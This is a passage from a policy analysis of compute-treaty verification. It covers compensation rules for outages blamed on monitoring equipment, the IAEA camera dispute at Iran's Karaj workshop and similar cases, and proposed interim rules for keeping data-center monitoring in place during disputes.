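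Section 70 covers damage to the equipment but doesn't mention lost production or damage from instruments that inspectors install, so the hypothetical operator would have difficulty using it to claim for idle accelerators. Under Section 103, nothing in the Act makes Australia liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do. So even if an OPCW inspector broke an owner's computer, the owner might have trouble getting the Australian government to pay.

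Requiring the host state to pay compensation first helps the inspectorate, because a government that might never recover the money has a reason to examine a private operator's claim before supporting it. This check is absent if the government runs the data center itself.

| Route | What the operator must do | Who finally bears the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the inspectorate | Win before a body that the treaty opens to companies | The states that fund the inspectorate | Immunity, unless the treaty provides a way around it |
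| Shared fund | Show that the equipment caused the outage, or rely on a presumption | The contributors | One defect at many sites could empty it |
| Insurance | Show that the policy covers the loss | Insurers and, through premiums, operators | Exclusions for state-backed attacks |
| Payment by the host state | Claim under national law | The host state, unless it recovers the money | Protection differs from country to country |

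### What the invented operator would receive

The outage counts gave a 62.5% probability that the treaty equipment caused the nine-hour outage. An all-or-nothing rule pays the full $500,000 if that probability meets the standard of proof, and nothing otherwise. A proportional rule pays 62.5% of the loss, or $312,500. The table shows how other choices would change the payment, assuming no cap applies and ignoring repair costs and the electricity saved.

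| Rule | Payment |
|---|---|
| All or nothing, if "more likely than not" is enough | $500,000 |
| All or nothing, if the probability must reach 75% | Nothing |
| Proportional to the 62.5% probability | $312,500 |
| Proportional, including a 70% chance that the inspectorate's installer made the mistake | $218,750 |
| Proportional to 62.5%, but excluding time lost because the backup switch failed | About $39,000 |

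A proportional rule always pays the wrong amount in an individual case, since the equipment either caused the outage or did not, but over many cases the errors tend to cancel out. If 100 operators brought identical claims totaling $50 million, each with a 62.5% probability that the equipment caused the outage, the equipment would have caused about $31 million of the losses. The proportional rule would pay roughly that total. An all-or-nothing rule would pay $50 million if 62.5% met the standard of proof, and nothing otherwise.

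The two rules also create different incentives to lie. If the hypothetical operator hid half of its earlier outages, the calculated probability would rise to 81%. Its payment would then increase by about $94,000 under the proportional rule, but from zero to $500,000 under an all-or-nothing rule with a 75% threshold.

The proportional rule would suit a fund that handled many small claims using outage records. For a large claim, investigators would normally have examined the meter, the terminal and the logs, and that evidence might move the probability that the equipment caused the outage close to zero or 100%. A tribunal could then use an all-or-nothing rule with less risk that a few percentage points would decide the result.

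## Keeping monitoring in place during a dispute

Arbitrators might take one to three years to decide who is responsible for an outage, but an operator that blames a treaty meter will want to disconnect it the same day. If the meter stays off until the ruling, the host can compute unmonitored in the meantime, even if its complaint is false. A treaty therefore needs interim rules that settle what happens to the equipment and the site while a dispute is undecided. Without such rules, a 2021 dispute over four IAEA cameras in Iran left a workshop unmonitored for about six months.

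### The cameras at Karaj

The workshop, at the TESA Karaj complex west of Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The cameras were there under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. An Iranian law of December 2020 restricted inspectors' access unless Washington lifted the sanctions, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj*. From February 2021, Iran let the cameras keep recording but held the recordings, which the IAEA would receive only if the parties restored the deal. This arrangement was due to expire on June 24.

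On June 23 an apparent sabotage attack damaged the site. Iran blamed Israel and removed all four cameras. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that the agency asked to see them in July and again in August. Iran showed them to inspectors on September 4, 73 days after the attack. One camera was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. The inspectors sealed the storage media from the other three without examining the contents.

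On September 12 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that inspectors could service "the identified equipment" in Iran. Iran allowed this everywhere except the workshop at Karaj, where it turned inspectors away on September 26, according to the IAEA. Iran then argued that the agreement had never covered Karaj, while Grossi insisted that it excluded no location. Listing the cameras by serial number and location would have left much less to dispute.

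#### The hacking claim

In October Iran told the agency that Iranian security and judicial authorities were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. It asked the agency to waive the cameras' immunity so that investigators could examine them. According to the IAEA's November report, which has the same title as the September one, Grossi refused the waiver but offered to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present. He "categorically" rejected the idea that the cameras had helped anyone attack the site, because the agency checks each one on delivery and tracks it from then on.

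Grossi made the same case in public on December 17, when he took a sample camera to a press conference. He called the accusation "absurd". According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that a cyberattack was impossible because the camera was not connected to a network, and that physical tampering would leave a trace.

These are good reasons to doubt the hacking claim, but they came from the organization that owned the cameras and had between 1,000 and 2,000 like them around the world. A check on delivery could also miss a flaw built into the product. Iran presented the claim as something it was still investigating, and the published accounts contain no evidence for it and no mention of an independent laboratory examining the surviving cameras.

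Iran said the attack had destroyed the missing memory unit. An unnamed Iranian official added that the IAEA should answer for failing to prevent such sabotage, according to Iranian state media outlet Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). Grossi said it was "very strange" that the unit had disappeared. An explosion could destroy a memory unit, but the agency did not receive even fragments, and Iran alone had held the remains for more than two months. The footage was still missing in February 2022, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran moves centrifuge parts production out of disputed site* (2022).

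Eslami had also given a different reason for removing the cameras, saying in September 2021 that they were unnecessary because the other parties to the nuclear deal had not kept their commitments (The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*). The remark may have been for a domestic audience. But if it gave the real reason, no examination of the cameras would have satisfied Iran.

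#### The December agreement

Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement on December 15, after the United States had threatened to call a special meeting of the agency's Board of Governors. Under the terms the IAEA (2021) published, Iranian security and judicial officials would analyze a sample camera in front of inspectors on December 19, and the agency would install new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. Iran and the agency would also continue talks on other safeguards questions.

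Iran's spokesman, however, said the settlement was not a new agreement, and that Iran had allowed the cameras back because the IAEA had met three conditions, according to AFP's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA cameras for nuclear site* (2021). The conditions were an investigation of the sabotage, the agency's condemnation of it, and a technical and security check of the new cameras. Of these, only the camera check appears in the agency's published terms.

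The IAEA (2022) confirmed that it had the new cameras in place by the end of December. Once the two sides agreed, checking a sample and reinstalling the cameras took about two weeks. The technical work therefore accounts for little of the six-month gap, though Iran could argue that its judicial inquiry needed more time.

Iran may have used the gap to make centrifuge parts. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the workshop had produced parts for about 170 centrifuges since August. The newspaper found no evidence that Iran had diverted them to secret work. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that when Grossi was asked whether new centrifuges at the Fordow enrichment plant came from Karaj, he said that "would be a logical conclusion". The agency could not check because it had no recordings from those months.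 Nobody has publicly established how much the workshop made, what happened to the memory unit, or whether the cameras played any part in the attack.

### Technical complaints and political ones

In an earlier Iranian accusation, Fereydoun Abbasi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2012 that explosives had cut the power lines from the city of Qom to Fordow on August 17. He said an inspector had asked early the next morning to make an unannounced visit. "Does this visit have any connection to that detonation?" he asked, according to DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012). The Mail & Guardian reported that he named no culprit but suggested that the agency wanted to assess the damage.

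The link Abbasi suggested rested only on timing. If inspectors asked for an unannounced visit once every two weeks on average, there would be about a 7% chance of a request on any given morning.

In June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter because they went beyond what its basic safeguards agreement required. It gave no technical reason. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) describes inspectors taking down the first of the cameras the next day and sealing them in storage with their data. Grossi estimated that the agency could tolerate an interruption of "no more than three to four weeks" before it would need much stricter measures to check Iran's declarations.

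Iran has cited security as its reason for restricting inspections since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In June 2026, during talks on ending a second war, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

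Iran's deputy foreign minister said on November 15 that access would wait until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He also suggested that the agency probably wanted to measure how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would be blaming the victim (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. On November 29, Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).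 Iran had also demanded a condemnation in 2021, after the attack on Karaj.

The bombing interrupted the monitoring, and a government at war has reason to worry about who might learn the state of its damaged sites. Testing a camera cannot resolve that worry or satisfy a demand for a condemnation, but it can help engineers investigate a claim that someone hacked the camera. An AI treaty could therefore require a host that disconnects a device to state, in its first notice, which test result would lead it to accept the device back. A host with a real technical complaint can easily do this. If a host names no result, or refuses the device after it passes the test, the other parties can treat the removal as political.

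### Russia's temporary exemption

A host may also be able to stop inspections without breaking the treaty. On August 8, 2022, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection under New START. It relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol that allowed such exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". The host only had to notify the other side and explain why. As quoted in dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures*, the clause sets no time limit or cap on the number of exempt facilities, and it does not require the other side to agree.

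Russia complained that sanctions had stopped normal flights, closed the airspace its inspectors needed to cross and made transit visas harder to get, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles. Unequal access is a serious complaint in a treaty that depends on reciprocity, but exempting every site was a sweeping response to a travel problem. Inspections had been on hold since 2020, and the exemption prevented them from restarting. They never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

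A clause that let a data center host disconnect treaty equipment "temporarily" in "exceptional cases" would have the same weakness. Its drafters would need to set a maximum number of hours for the disconnection, limit it to devices on the affected circuit, and specify what happens when the time runs out.

### Legal limits on stopping the monitoring

Under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's Board can call on a state to act without delay if it decides that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. This applies "irrespective of whether procedures for the settlement of a dispute have been invoked", so a state cannot lawfully put off an urgent repair by starting an arbitration over who damaged the camera.

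The Board can only call on the state to act, however, and the state may refuse. Under paragraph 19, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency can no longer verify that no diversion has occurred, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. Paragraph 18 would also have been a doubtful basis for demanding access to Karaj, because the workshop made centrifuge parts and the cameras were there under the separate 2015 deal. Iran maintained that its steps under the September agreement were not "legal obligations". An AI treaty would avoid that argument if its binding text covered every device.

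A state can suspend monitoring even when it has no right to. In February 2021 Iran announced that it would stop applying a rule on giving the IAEA early design information about new facilities. Iran called the rule voluntary, but IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi replied that it was a legal obligation and that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending it.

General international law allows a state to suspend a treaty if the other side commits a material breach, which Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Article 65 requires the state to notify the other parties first and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. Hiding a device in the power meters to sabotage the host's data centers would probably be a material breach, but one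 loose terminal on a meter would fall far short.

A host might instead call the removal of equipment a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop its own breach. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must respond to an earlier breach and be proportionate to the injury. It must also be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The state must normally first call on the other side to comply, and it remains bound by any dispute procedure between them. The Commission's 2011 articles set similar limits when the target is an international organization.

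Removing treaty meters would often fail the tests for a lawful countermeasure. If the outage was an innocent accident, there may have been no breach to respond to. A host that disconnected meters at 40 sites because one had failed would be acting disproportionately. It also could not fully reverse the effect, because reconnecting a meter would not reveal what the accelerators computed while it was off. The host would also be acting at its own risk, because a tribunal that found no breach by the inspectorate would have to treat the removal as a breach by the host. An AI treaty could make this explicit by prohibiting both suspension and countermeasures against monitoring equipment, and in return give the host a limited right to disconnect a dangerous device.

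### Interim rules for a data center

The rules below are original suggestions based on these cases, not terms from a treaty or a published draft.

1. An operator may disconnect a device that it believes endangers the site, for at most 72 hours. It must notify the inspectorate within an hour.
2. The two sides start a substitute measure at once, from a list they agreed before installation.
3. The inspectorate replaces the device from sealed spares that the host has already examined and that both sides keep at the site.
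4. Accelerators that no equipment can monitor stay idle, after an hour to save their work.
5. When the 72 hours end, the device or its replacement goes back into service unless an expert panel votes to keep it out.
6. A party that acts in bad faith pays the other side's costs.

A monitoring gap of three or four weeks, which Grossi could tolerate in 2022, would be far too long for computing. Inspectors can still count centrifuges and drums of uranium after a gap, but a finished computation may leave nothing to count. In a day, 20,000 H100 accelerators running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. In a gap as long as the one at Karaj, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^26, above the threshold that California's 2025 law uses to define a frontier AI model.

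After an incident at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in April 2021, Iran cited safety and security concerns and kept inspectors out of the area between the rows of centrifuges. The IAEA and Iran then agreed on a temporary substitute way to check the centrifuges' status. If a data center's power meter failed, inspectors could clamp another meter around the same cable and compare its readings with the power company's. A gateway carrying all of a site's outside traffic would be harder to replace. Until a spare was ready, the only safe substitute might be to seal the outside connection, which would cut off the operator's customers.

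Keeping spares would avoid the delay of importing and examining new equipment, but spares of the same model would be useless if its design were flawed. The stock should therefore include equipment of a second design from another manufacturer.

The idling rule has a precedent at Karaj. In January 2022, Iran moved the production of centrifuge parts to Esfahan. According to the IAEA, inspectors sealed every production machine at Karaj before removing the new cameras, so no machine was left both unsealed and unwatched. At a data center, inspectors could seal the affected racks' breakers in the off position. The accelerators could restart as soon as the substitute worked. If one camera failed but the meters and seals still covered the racks, nothing would need to stop.

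Under the fifth rule, the device would automatically be put back if the parties disagreed, whereas under START I an impounded item stayed out of use during a deadlock. A host that still thought the device was dangerous could leave its accelerators switched off, since there is no reason for a treaty that limits computing to require their use.

### What idling would cost

Idling all 20,000 accelerators at the hypothetical site would cost $1.2 million a day (20,000 accelerators × 24 hours × $2.50 per accelerator-hour), or $3.6 million over the full 72 hours. The inspectorate would repay the operator if the panel found that the equipment or its installation was at fault. Without the idling requirement, an operator could disconnect a meter at no cost and gain 480,000 unobserved accelerator-hours a day.

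If *p* is the probability that the panel will find the equipment at fault, each idle day costs the operator (1 − *p*) × $1.2 million on average. An operator with a scorched meter as evidence and a 90% chance of winning would expect to lose $120,000 a day. An operator that had invented the fault and had a 5% chance of deceiving the panel would expect to lose $1.14 million a day.

Idling the data center can also cost more than the outage. The nine-hour failure at the invented site cost $500,000 in lost computing, less than half the cost of one idle day. If inspectors had a clamp-on meter working within four hours, idling would cost $200,000. Both sides would therefore have reason to prepare the substitute meter properly, because neither would know in advance who would have to pay.

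An honest operator could still lose money if investigators never found the cause, so it might leave a dangerous meter connected rather than risk that loss. A shared no-fault fund could cover the first 12 hours of idling ($600,000 at this site), whatever the cause. Limiting each site to one payment a year would keep an operator from collecting every month.

The cost would not deter a determined government. Idling the site for as long as the Karaj gap lasted would cost about $229 million, which a state might gladly pay for a military advantage. But if the idling rule works, the host would get no unmonitored computing, only time to tamper with the remaining equipment or a grievance to use in negotiations.

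The repayment rule also gives the inspectorate a reason to hide defects. If a design flaw idled 100 sites like this one, the inspectorate would owe $120 million a day. Suppose concealing a defect saves it $3.6 million per site and has a one in four chance of being discovered. Concealment then saves money on average unless the inspectorate owes at least four times that amount, $14.4 million per site, when caught. Even that penalty might not be enough, because member states would pay it, not the officials who hid the defect. Dismissing those officials and warning every host with the same device would probably be a better deterrent.

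### How each rule could fail

The table tests the six rules against a host with a real fault, a host that wants to escape monitoring, and an inspectorate that knows its device is defective.

| Rule | Honest host with a real fault | Dishonest host | Inspectorate that hides a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection for 72 hours | Can remove the danger at once | Gets three days at most, unless it can repeat the claim | Cannot keep the device running while it argues |
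| Immediate substitute | Can restart within hours | Loses the gap in monitoring that it wanted | Looks worse if the faults stop once its device is disconnected |
| Sealed spares | Gets a quick repair, unless the spare has the same flaw | Cannot stall by holding up a delivery | Risks exposure if the spare fails in the same way |
| Idling | Bears the cost until the panel decides | Gains no unmonitored computing | Has a financial reason to deny the defect |
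| Automatic return | May have to choose between a risky device and idle accelerators | Cannot win through deadlock | Gets its device back if the panel lacks the evidence |
| Costs for bad faith | Is safe only if honest mistakes carry no penalty | Pays if someone can prove the deception | Pays if someone can prove that it knew |

Returning the meter automatically is riskiest when the inspectorate is at fault, because the inspectorate holds the meter's firmware and test records. The panel should be able to require the inspectorate to hand these over within 24 hours. If it failed to do so, the meter would stay out and the substitute would remain in place. Jointly held reference units would also let investigators look for a defect without the inspectorate's help.

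A dishonest host's best tactic would be to damage each replacement to start a new 72-hour period. To prevent this, the rules could require the panel's advance consent for a second disconnection at the same cabinet within 90 days, except in an emergency such as a fire. The inspectorate could also point a camera at the cabinet.

Penalties for bad faith need a strict standard of proof, such as clear and convincing evidence. If operators could be penalized for a mistaken claim, they would hesitate to disconnect a meter that was smoking. A host that made an honest mistake would bear only its own idling costs. A host that faked the fault would also pay for the investigation and the replacement, and could lose for a year the right to disconnect equipment without permission.

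At Karaj, rules like these would have required Iran to report the damage within an hour and keep the machines sealed until replacement cameras were working. Iran could still have examined the cameras in front of inspectors. Resuming production in August without cameras would have broken a clear rule, regardless of what "identified equipment" meant.

### When a state has decided to leave

Interim rules depend on the host wanting to remain in the treaty, or at least to appear to. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors, and it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. Spare cameras and an expert panel would have made no difference, because a government that controls the building can always cut the cables.

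A state can also formally remain in a treaty while keeping inspectors away. Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its foreign ministry spokesman said in November 2026 that it had never stopped meeting its obligations to the IAEA.

Fixed deadlines can at least reveal such a decision sooner. If a host was running its accelerators and still refused to reconnect a meter after the 72-hour deadline, the other parties could tell without an engineer that it had broken the treaty. They would still have to agree on a response, and the host might be willing to accept whatever they chose. Seventeen months after the June 2025 strikes, the four Western governments at the IAEA were still asking Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites.
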